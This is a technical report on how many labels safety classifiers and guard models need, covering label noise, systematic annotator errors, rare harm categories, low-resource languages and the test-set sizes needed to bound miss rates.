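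The floor doesn't seem to result from the last-token probe being too simple. On the truth task, replacing the probe's single layer of weights with a small neural network changed AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models, with a million training labels. Reading more of the model's layers and tokens helped in small models, where the all-layer probe beat the last-token probe by 0.08 with a million labels. In the two largest Qwen2.5 models, the difference was under 0.005.

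With few labels, the simpler last-token probe is the better choice. On the 32B model, it beat the all-layer probe on the truth task up to about 9,100 labels, after which the all-layer probe did better. On the 72B model with 32 labels, the last-token probe led by 0.28. The table of label counts is for the all-layer probe, so it may overstate how many labels a team needs to reach the easier targets.

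Chatbot training further reduces the number of labels needed. Qwen2.5 models with this training had lower probe error than the base models at every size, and the fitted value of B for the last-token probe fell from 281 to 16. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the chatbot versions' error by 0.084 on average. Companies mostly monitor chatbots, so the base-model figures are probably pessimistic for many deployed probes, although these comparisons cover only the truth task.

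### From the test set to real traffic

The study's label counts also look too low because half of the examples in each dataset are positive, far more than in ordinary traffic. The 920 labels that the 7B model needed on general harm would include about 460 harmful requests. If 1% of a company's traffic were harmful, someone labelling random messages would have to read about 46,000 to find that many.

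The jailbreak and prompt-injection tests contain new requests, but in disguises that also appear in the training data (261 for jailbreaks and 65 for prompt injection). The label counts therefore show how much data a classifier needs to recognise requests in familiar disguises. More labels of the same kind might not help with an unfamiliar disguise. The truth task is stricter in this respect because its test statements come from relations that are absent from the training data.

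Wu and Wei trained only probes, so their numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuned guard models. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations and might reach a lower floor. It also adjusts far more weights, so it could need more or fewer labels to approach that floor.

The most important gap is performance at strict thresholds, which AUROC doesn't measure. In an appendix, Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the miss rate (the share of positive examples the probe fails to catch) at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The laws fitted about as well as before, with typical deviations of 0.022 to 0.058 for the all-layer probe at the 1% rate. This suggests the curves have a similar shape. The appendix doesn't give the new floors or the number of labels needed to reach a particular miss rate, and these could differ greatly from the AUROC results.

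A small gain in AUROC could let a probe catch many more harmful requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless examples follow two bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false-positive rate a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch 30% of harmful examples, one with 0.95 would catch 50%, and one with 0.99 would catch 83%. On general harm, going from 920 to 19,000 labels adds only 5 points of AUROC for the 7B model, but under this assumption it would raise the share of harmful requests caught from 30% to 50%.

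Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. LeanGuard, which has an F1 of about 83, caught only 45% of harmful examples at a 1% false-positive rate in Na's tests.

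## Can more data make up for wrong labels?

A learning curve can flatten because some of the labels are wrong. People who build large training sets accept cheap labels partly because they expect the errors to average out. Whether they do depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number.

More labels can overcome random noise, where every example is equally likely to be mislabelled, as when a tired rater presses the wrong key. They don't help with systematic noise, where the same mistake is repeated on the same kind of example, as when a whole team of raters misreads one clause of the policy. More labels can even make a classifier more confident in that mistake.

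### Why random errors average out

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the text says. A classifier with true error R then disagrees with the labels in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − η) × R, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η × (1 − R). Adding the two gives:

measured disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × R

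Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of noise in 1988. As long as η is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Given enough labels, the best classifier therefore still disagrees with them least. When η is one half, the labels are random and every classifier has the same expected disagreement with them.

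Random label noise makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. With clean labels, a perfect classifier disagrees with none of them and a classifier with 10% error disagrees with 10%. With 20% noise, the two figures become 20% and 26%, and with 40% noise they become 40% and 42%. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)².

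| Random noise | Gap between a perfect classifier and one with 10% error | Labels needed, compared with clean labels | Value of one noisy label in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times | 0.64 |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 times | 0.36 |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times | 0.16 |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times | 0.04 |

The full theorem covers a learner that picks whichever of H candidate classifiers disagrees least with the labels, when one of the candidates is perfect. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

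m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

labels. With 1,000 candidates, an error of 5% and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 23,500 labels at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. These totals are guarantees for the worst case, and fine-tuning a pretrained model is a different procedure, so the totals themselves say little about real guard models. The factor in the table is the more useful part.

Diochnos also describes models of uneven noise, in which some examples are harder to label than others. If the chance of an error stays below one half for every kind of example, most labels of each kind are still right, and collecting more of them still helps.

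### Flipping a guard model's labels at random

Na tested this on LeanGuard, the small text encoder trained on GuardReasoner's data. He flipped a share of the training labels, each independently, and compared LeanGuard's average F1 with that of a 220-million-parameter T5 model trained on the same task.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
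| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost almost twice as much. With 10% of its labels flipped, LeanGuard still matched the smallest GuardReasoner model, which had trained on the original labels. The LeanGuard results come from a single run at each noise level. Repeat runs on the original labels varied by about 0.3 points, so the overall decline is clear, but the size of the drop from one noise level to the next is uncertain.

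These results allow a rough check of the formula, which implies that the full set of 127,465 examples should be worth about 46,000 unflipped ones at 20% noise and 20,000 at 30%. Errors already in the original labels don't affect this comparison if they are random, because the factors for old and new noise multiply. LeanGuard scored 81.43 when it trained on a quarter of the original data, or about 32,000 examples. Its score on the full set should therefore be a little higher than that at 20% noise, where it was 81.54, and a little lower at 30%, where it was 80.56. The agreement may be partly luck, since the guard trained on a quarter of the data also had fewer weight updates.

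Na also tried two loss functions that researchers often use with noisy labels. On the original data, label smoothing scored 82.88 and generalised cross-entropy scored 81.83, while ordinary training averaged 82.90. So random noise may not be what limits the guard's score.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Na flipped labels without regard to the content of the text. Real annotators make mistakes for reasons that several of them may share.

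A policy might forbid helping someone poison a person but allow medical questions about overdoses. If crowd workers overlook the exception, they will label all of these medical questions as harmful. When these questions make up 2% of a training set of 100,000, 2,000 labels are wrong and the rest are right. Despite this low noise rate, a classifier that fits the labels will flag any nurse's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous.

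If raters all label harmless overdose questions as harmful, more labels from the same raters strengthen the error. The probability that such a question is harmful can be estimated simply by adding one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless label to the real ones, then taking the share that are harmful. After 10 questions, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. After 2,000, it is 99.95%. If the raters had instead made random mistakes on 30% of these questions, the estimate would have settled near 30%, and the classifier would have learnt that the questions are harmless.

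Asking more people to label each example has the same limitation. If three raters err independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time when each has a 20% chance of error, but about 65% of the time when a confusing clause raises that chance to 60%.

Wrong labels also do more damage when they are concentrated on certain kinds of example. Diochnos considers an adversary who corrupts just over half the labels on kinds of example that make up 10% of the data. Only about 5% of all labels are then wrong, but the classifier gets that whole 10% wrong. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, enough data would bring the error close to zero.

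*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives a learning method that does better against such an adversary. Its guaranteed error approaches the share of corrupted labels, about 5% in this case, and more data doesn't lower it below that. Annotators who misread a clause make errors that are concentrated in the same way, even though they aren't adversaries.

Some biases are easier to correct. Suppose raters miss 60% of all harmful examples, whatever the type, and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Harmful examples are then labelled "harmful" 40% of the time, and harmless ones 5% of the time. The classifier can still learn to rank them correctly, and its developer can lower the threshold. According to Diochnos, the usual condition for this kind of noise is that the two error rates add up to less than 100%. A new threshold wouldn't help with the overdose questions, because the classifier scores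 them as high as real requests for poison.

Labels from models carry the same risk. Diochnos notes that a model trained on earlier data may mislabel some parts of a new dataset more than half the time. If one model produces a million labels, they all depend on how that model applies the policy.

### How noisy real safety labels are

If noise is purely random, the best possible classifier disagrees with the labels at exactly the noise rate, so a model's error rate on labels it hasn't seen puts an upper limit on random noise. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models to predict the human labels in two public datasets. Accuracy was 90% on the BeaverTails examples about drugs and weapons, and 76% on WildGuardMix, so random noise is at most about 10% in the first and 24% in the second. The true rates are probably lower, because some of the errors will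 be the model's own mistakes. This test can't detect systematic noise, because a model learns to predict a misreading that annotators share as easily as a correct rule.

Another approach is to have a stronger model label the data again. In *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of guard models for companies, a teacher model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels. Most of its changes cleared items that had been marked as failures. If those changes were right, the original errors ran mostly in one direction, whereas the formula assumes even noise. But the teacher may have been wrong in some cases, so the real error rate may be well above or below 21%. The DT-Guard team's filter kept only 58% of its pool, and the share it removed may also be well above or below the real error rate.

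Random noise is also a poor explanation for Google's result with advertisements. The crowd labels had kappas of 0.59 and 0.41 with experts, which would correspond to about 20% and 29% random noise on a test set with 40% harmful examples. At those rates, 100,000 crowd labels should be as useful as at least 17,000 clean ones, far more than the few hundred expert labels that beat them. The expert labels probably did better because the crowd's errors were systematic, or because the examples were chosen and balanced differently.

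### Wrong labels in the test set

Test sets have wrong labels too, and these limit the score that even a perfect classifier can get. The limit on F1 can be low when few prompts are harmful. Suppose 7% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, about the share in ToxicChat, and 2% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 14 harmful prompts are labelled harmless and 186 harmless prompts are labelled harmful, so a perfect classifier gets an F1 of only 0.87.

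Random errors in test labels also make progress look smaller. With 10% of test labels wrong, an improvement in true accuracy from 90% to 95% shows up as a rise from 82% to 86%. Systematic errors can make a learning curve look flat while the classifier is still improving, because it loses points each time it applies the correct rule to a mislabelled example.

Liu and colleagues tried correcting the labels used to test GuardReasoner. They sampled cases in which the guard disagreed with the label and asked three annotators, all with master's degrees and experience with language models, to label them again. The annotators could see the guard's verdict and explanation. They agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. The table gives F1 before and after the correction, with no retraining. The general model in the last row differs by task.

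| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1 → 89.9 | 81.2 → 87.0 | 90.0 → 96.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5 → 69.4 | 65.0 → 66.9 | 56.3 → 60.8 |
| A general model | 78.0 → 81.3 (GPT-4o) | 77.0 → 80.5 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 90.3 → 90.5 (GPT-4) |

After annotators changed some of the labels, GuardReasoner's average rose from 84.1 to 91.0, closing 43% of the gap to a perfect score. This almost certainly overstates the effect of wrong labels. The annotators only reviewed cases that counted against GuardReasoner, so every label they changed counted in its favour. They didn't review cases where the guard and the label might both be wrong. They also saw the guard's explanations, which may have swayed them in debatable cases. Llama Guard 3 gained much less, and its score on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 79.7 to 77.7.

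Some of the corrections were probably right, because Gemini's score on harmful replies rose by 3.5 points after the corrections, and Gemini had no part in building GuardReasoner. GPT-4o's gain is weaker evidence because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used to train GuardReasoner. A fairer correction would also have covered a random sample of cases where the guard agreed with the label, with the guard's verdict hidden from the annotators.

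Even this imperfect correction makes it more likely that wrong test labels explain part of the plateau in Sreedhar and colleagues' guards.

### Throwing away more than half of a dataset

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, cleaned training labels instead. They were building a video guard model from SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos that an automated system had labelled. In a random sample, they found several clear mistakes, including a video of unverified medical claims labelled "safe".

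Their filter estimates how each training video affects the model's performance on 644 validation videos by comparing gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's weights. If the gradients for a training video and a validation video point in similar directions, training on the first should reduce the model's loss on the second. The filter keeps a training video only if it helps, on average, with validation videos in its own category and doesn't hurt performance on the validation set as a whole.

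The filter kept 48,337 videos, about 40% of the roughly 121,000 the team had. The paper's figure of 2.4% is a share of the full SafeWatch dataset, of which only 6.05% is public. The team then trained the whole system on three versions of the data and tested it on 535 AI-generated videos.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All public videos | 73.9% | 73.6 |
| Random subset, same size and mix of categories as the filtered set | 73.0% | 70.9 |
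| Filtered set | 76.7% | 75.3 |

The random subset serves as a control. It shows that using fewer videos hurt the classifier slightly, but choosing which videos to use more than made up for the loss. For this dataset, the extra 60% of videos made the classifier worse.

The filter removes any video that doesn't help on the validation set, so some of the 60% it discarded may have been labelled correctly, as Nahin and colleagues acknowledge. It removed 80% of the videos labelled as violence but only 27% of those labelled as illegal activity. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the videos that the filter kept. Their kappa with the original labels was 0.87 and 0.86, about as high as their kappa with each other (0.89). The team reports no such check on the discarded videos, so readers can't tell how much the filter improved label accuracy.

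The method also depends on accurate validation labels. If the people who labelled those 644 videos had misread a clause in the same way as the automated system, the filter would tend to keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones. But if the validation labels are accurate, a few hundred of them can help to filter more than a hundred thousand automated ones.

### Buying more labels or checking the old ones

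When label errors are random, the choice between cheaper and more accurate labels depends mostly on price. An expert label that costs ten times as much as a crowd label is better value only if the crowd's error rate is above 34%, the rate at which a crowd label is worth a tenth of a clean one. In the study of German TikTok comments, a human label cost about 74 times as much as one from GPT-5.2, so even if the human labels had been perfect, GPT-5.2 would have been better value at any random error rate below 44%.

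A team can also spend its budget on collecting several labels for each example. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares this with labelling new examples once each, and finds that the total number of labels needed grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² either way. Labelling new examples is slightly more efficient in theory, but repeated labels make more sense when examples are scarce, as they are for rare harms.

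This arithmetic doesn't apply if the errors are systematic, so a team should first check whether they are. Experts can relabel a sample and note where they disagree with the existing labels. If the disagreements are spread evenly, the team can keep buying cheap labels. If many of them concern one topic or one clause, the team should stop buying labels, correct the instructions and relabel that part of the data.

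Many teams save expert time by checking only disputed cases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three models from different companies relabelled conversations from nine safety datasets. The team accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories, and people judged the disputed ones. This efficiently finds mistakes made by a single model but, like DT-Guard's filter, misses mistakes that the models share.

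A small random audit can also miss the problem. For *ProGuard* (2025), a guard for text and images, models relabelled existing data by majority vote. People then checked 300 random items and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. In the overdose example, a sample of 300 would include about six overdose questions. Even if the experts rejected all six labels, overall agreement would still be 98%, and the team would notice the pattern only if it sorted the disagreements by topic. It could then correct all 2,000 labels by rewriting one instruction and sending the overdose questions back to the crowd.

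## How rare harm categories go missing from training sets

A small random sample can leave out a whole kind of harm. If a category makes up a share p of harmful examples, a random set of n harmful examples contains np examples from that category on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − p)^n. When the share is 0.1%, a set of 500 contains 0.5 examples on average and has a 61% chance of containing none, while a set of 10,000 contains 10 on average. The table gives the average number for other shares and set sizes, with the chance of none in brackets where it is above 0.1%.

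| Category's share of harmful examples | Set of 500 | Set of 10,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 (0.7%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 (61%) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 (95%) | 1 (37%) | 10 |

If a policy has 20 rare categories, each making up 0.1% of harmful examples, a random set of 500 harmful examples would miss about 12 of them. One or two examples of a category may not help much either, since even Google's small expert-labelled sets held 100 or more harmful advertisements. Collecting 100 examples of a 0.1% category by random sampling takes about 100,000 harmful examples. If 1% of traffic is harmful, annotators would have to read about 10 million messages to find that many.

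Teams can avoid missing rare harms by listing the harms they care about and then finding or generating examples of each, as the HaloGuard 1.0 team did. Harms they don't think to list will still enter the training set only by chance, if at all.

### How an average hides the gap

A classifier's overall recall is the average of its recall in each category, weighted by the category's share of the harmful test examples. A classifier that catches nothing in a 0.1% category and 90% of the other harmful examples therefore has an overall recall of 89.9%. Self-harm accounts for 89 of the 6,769 harmful prompts in Llama Guard's data, or 1.3%, so a classifier that missed all of them would lose at most 1.3 points of overall recall.

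A weak category lowers the average score more when it makes up more of the test set. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives an example from a related setting, a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test set. After standard training, the chatbot gave harmful replies to 29.7% of test prompts in these categories and 16.5% in the others, or about 22% overall. If the test set had had the same mix as the training set, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

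The rare categories could also be harder, so scarcity may not be the only cause. A staged version of the training cut the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, and the rare categories still did worse, but by a much smaller margin.

Giving every category equal weight in the average score makes a gap easier to see, provided each category has enough test examples. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested a guard for AI agents on five categories, one of which had only two examples. Leaving out that category raised one model's average F1 from 60 to 75.

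### Searching live traffic for rare harms

OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of how to find rare harms. It describes a moderation classifier with eight categories. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, annotators would need to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 cases of self-harm, and almost 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

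The team used active learning instead, in a loop with three steps:

1. The current classifier scores a large random sample of traffic, after the team has masked personal information.
2. The team selects prompts in three ways: at random, from those that score above a threshold for some category, and by uncertainty sampling.
3. The team adjusts the selection for variety, annotators label it, and the classifier trains again with the new labels.

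The adjustment for variety makes each group's share of the selection proportional to the square root of its size. If one group of prompts is 100 times as large as another, it gets only 10 times as many places.

To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues started two classifiers from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, a classifier scored 500,000 prompts from live traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. One classifier received random prompts and the other received prompts selected by the loop. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 6,000 labels, roughly the number labelled over the three rounds.

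| Category | Share of random prompts | Share of selected prompts | Gain | In 6,000 random labels | In 6,000 selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times | 5 | 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times | 2 | 40 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times | 15 | 256 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times | 14 | 145 |

About 40% of the selected prompts fell into at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifier trained on selected prompts also improved more in every category.

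Like Google's clustering method, the loop can miss a kind of harm that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Only the random selection can find it, and 1,000 random prompts would contain about one case of self-harm of any kind.

A team therefore needs another source for its first examples. Public datasets contained little about self-harm, so OpenAI had GPT-3 write some, using a template filled in with a randomly chosen kind of self-harm, narrator, type of text and word to include. Annotators labelled the results, which became the first training data for the category. When a category was still scarce after several rounds of active learning, a model wrote new examples based on the few real ones, and people labelled those too. This improved the classifier, but adding much more generated text, with labels taken from the prompts instead of from annotators, made it worse.

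In another experiment, a classifier trained on a large dataset still did poorly on a category the data barely covered. Markov and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and close to the share of harmful examples for one that guesses. With about 90,000 labelled public examples, the classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm on live traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, though the team had designed many of them to reduce false alarms about identity groups. Adding 60,000 labelled prompts from live traffic raised it to 0.621.

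Unlabelled traffic also helped when the team had no labelled traffic. During training, a second network learnt to distinguish public text from live traffic using the classifier's internal representations, while the classifier learnt to make the two harder to tell apart. With 100,000 unlabelled prompts, this technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, but it added only 0.01 once the team had included the labelled traffic.

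Rare categories make label checks misleading as well. If almost everything is harmless, an auditor will agree with almost all of an annotator's labels. OpenAI's auditors therefore checked each category separately. For each one, they took 10 examples that annotators labelled as harmful, to find wrong flags, and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%, to find harm that annotators missed.

### Whether classifiers recognise harms they never saw

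A harm missing from the training set matters less if a classifier can recognise it by its resemblance to harms it was trained on. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested this with an 86-million-parameter text encoder that labels prompts and highlights the words that explain each label. They chose four risk topics at random from WildGuard's dataset, removed every training example on them and retrained the model. The table gives F1 on test prompts about each topic.

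| Removed topic | Topic in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Three of the four scores barely changed, which suggests that the guard had learnt something general about harmful requests. But most of the removed topics were similar to topics that stayed in the training data. Disinformation is the clearest case, because a separate topic about causing harm through misinformation remained. Fraud overlaps with cyberattacks and the misuse of private information, and violence overlaps with hate speech.

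Copyright was not obviously similar to any other topic. A request to reproduce a protected book can be polite, and it breaks the policy because of who owns the text. Islam and Surdeanu call the F1 score of 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic, but it may reflect poor recall, the share of unsafe prompts caught. They say the dataset assigns topics only to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100%, and the fall in F1 from 87.3 to 62.2 means that recall fell from about 77% to 45%.

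A test without harmless prompts also can't show whether the guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on an unfamiliar topic or simply flags anything that sounds threatening. Including harmless questions about violence or fraud would help distinguish the two. For each unfamiliar topic, a stricter experiment would also remove closely related topics from the training data.

Balashankar and colleagues measured how well a classifier ranks harmful and harmless comments when one category is new. They split a set of Wikipedia comments into five categories: toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. They trained PaLM 62B on four and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, well above guessing but too low for a filter. Prompt-tuning on five examples of the new category raised this to between 0.74 and 0.82. Also adding the 100 most similar comments from the other four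 categories raised it to between 0.86 and 0.92 with the two best similarity measures.

These categories overlap a good deal. The labels for toxic and obscene comments have a correlation of 0.68, so the training data already included many comments similar to those in a new category. The method also improved results for categories with weaker correlations, but it can only reuse examples already in the training data. A team adding a copyright rule to a guard trained on threats and insults might find no useful examples.

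A model that detects harmful content may still fail to detect that the harm is new. *ProGuard* removed half the categories from the policy in the prompt and tested whether models could identify the harms that no longer fitted any category. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, tended to assign these harms to the remaining categories, and their F1 scores ranged from 15 to 57 across seven test sets. The larger ProGuard model, whose training included cases with missing categories, scored between 57 and 68. A team that looks for gaps by counting flags in each category might therefore see a new harm only as growth in an old category, or not at all if the classifier misses it.

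### Adding a category to a finished guard

A team that discovers a missing category may not need to retrain the whole guard. SingGuard-NSFA, from Ant Group, detects attacks on AI agents, such as hidden instructions and attempts to steal data. Its categories deliberately exclude ordinary harmful content such as violence or pornography. After training the main model, Li and colleagues froze it and added small classifiers called heads. Each head is a kind of probe, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units that takes the model's activations at the last token as input. The team can add a head without changing the model or the other heads.

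To test whether this works for harms that the frozen model's safety training had not covered, Li and colleagues trained a head on labelled examples of hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The head scored an F1 of 86.5 on prompts and 87.1 on replies, within a point of the best of 13 other models on each test. The frozen model evidently represented these harms well enough for a small head to detect them.

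They then tried the reverse, adding heads for attacks on agents to a frozen copy of Llama Guard 3. On their test of user requests, recall rose from 52.5% to 94.1% and F1 from 67.7 to 85.2, but false alarms became much more common. The published recall, F1 and numbers of test examples imply that precision fell from 95% to about 78% and the false-positive rate rose from about 2% to 23%. The test contains many hard negatives, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

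Neither experiment shows that a new category needs only a few labels. The training data for the Llama Guard heads came from a pool of 935,405 labelled requests, which 74 language models had helped to generate. Computation is a much smaller obstacle than finding labelled data. Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added only about 9 milliseconds to each request, so a company could run a separate head for every harm it can name, but it would still have to find examples of each one.

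### Harms that are secret or illegal to collect

For some harms, a team can't simply search for more examples. Few people outside governments know which questions about nuclear weapons would help someone build one, and those who know can't share everything. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier for such conversations that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons.

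NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how many training examples this took, or whether the classifier learnt from labelled examples at all.

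For testing, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. With synthetic prompts, the NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to reveal its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the intended ones, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

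The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm in everyday use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

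Anthropic then ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, where conversations were less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about that news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

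The false alarms show that the test set lacked ordinary conversations about the news. Harmful conversations that the classifier misses are much harder to find. The red team used deliberately concerning prompts, so its results are weak evidence about subtler ones, and Anthropic gives no estimate of recall on real traffic. Any warning sign that is classified information would presumably be missing from the list, and the company would have no way to notice.

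Outside researchers have even less information. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says that the several AI companies in this joint project will publish material only after experts have reviewed it, because the information could be dangerous. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents the kind of independent check that exposed weaknesses in public guards.

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, with narrow exceptions, so most teams can't collect a training set or share one for others to check. Generating images doesn't solve this where the law covers those too. Text is easier to handle. OpenAI's 2022 classifier included sexual content involving minors as a category, and its score on live traffic rose from 0.592 with public text alone to 0.911 with synthetic examples and labelled traffic added. For images, written descriptions like those SafeVision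 used for its new categories could define the harm without anyone holding an example, but Xu and colleagues did not test them on this category.

### Languages with little training data

Languages, like harms, can be rare in a training set. When a language is rare, the harms themselves may still be familiar, so the classifier may only have to recognise them in unfamiliar words.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chatbots, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In languages with more than 1%, such as English and Japanese, the chatbots refused 87.9% of harmful requests on average. In six languages with less than 0.1%, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, they refused 43.9%. They still answered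 harmless requests normally in those six languages, refusing only 9.8%, so their main failure was answering harmful ones.

The researchers then looked for signs of harm in the models' activations, using a very simple probe. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten well-covered languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a direction from harmless towards harmful. A new prompt's harm score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

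The probe still ranked prompts well in languages missing from its training data. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some where the chatbot usually complied with harmful requests. But harmful prompts in the rarer languages got lower scores, so a threshold set on the well-covered languages missed many of them.

Resetting the threshold with just one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones in the new language often improved F1. With so few labels, keeping the direction from the well-covered languages and moving only the threshold usually worked better than learning a new direction. Aziz and colleagues also used a version of the probe that used 32 examples of each kind to decide when to push a chatbot towards refusing. This widened the gap between the chatbot's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5.

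These savings depend on labels in other languages, since the ten well-covered ones supplied up to 4,600 training prompts. One or two examples are also too few to set a threshold for a strict false-positive rate. To hold false alarms to 1%, a team would need at least several hundred harmless examples in that language to see how high the top 1% score. Harmless examples are much easier to find than harmful ones.

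How well the probe worked across languages also depended on the model. In Gemma, a probe calibrated on one rare language had an average F1 of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the others. In Llama, the average fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A team using Llama would therefore need a few labels in every language, while a team using Gemma might need them in only one rare language.

A shift in scores, this time up instead of down, could also explain why HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flagged so many harmless prompts in Indic languages. Its developers could check by measuring AUROC separately in each language. If AUROC is high, a separate threshold for each language would remove many false alarms without retraining. If it is low, the guard separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly in those languages and needs better examples or a stronger base model.

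## How many labels it takes to test a classifier

A team that has collected examples of a rare harm can't use them all for training. It needs some to test whether the classifier catches that harm, and others to decide where to set the threshold. The number of test examples needed depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out, not on how the classifier was trained. Pretraining and active learning may cut a training set from 100,000 labels to 400, but they don't make a test with 30 examples any more precise.

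### When a test shows no errors

A classifier that misses 5% of cases of a rare harm still has a 21% chance of catching all 30 examples in a test set. The chance is 74% if it misses 1% of cases and 4% if it misses 10%. These figures are (1 − p)^30, where p is the true miss rate, and assume the examples are independent.

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest miss rate that remains possible after n examples is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

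p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test of n examples finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading about an operation with no reported complications. If a safety classifier misses none of 30 harmful examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 examples, the limit falls to about 1%. If it raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples, its false-positive rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 false flags in a million harmless requests. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged none of its harmless test prompts, but if there were only about 80 of them, its true false-positive rate could be almost 4%.

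When harm is rare, a classifier that raises no false alarms in testing may still be wrong about most of what it flags in use. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If one healthy person in 13,000 gets a false positive, only 4.9% of positive results are right, compared with 100% if none do. A trial of 13,000 healthy people with no false positives couldn't distinguish between these two rates. By the rule of three, that result would even be consistent with a rate of three in 13,000, at which fewer than 2% of positive results would be right.

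The rule applies only if the examples are independent. If a team writes 30 requests and paraphrases each one ten times, it has 300 examples, but a classifier that recognises one version of a request will probably recognise the others. Testing on all 300 may therefore be little more informative than testing on 30.

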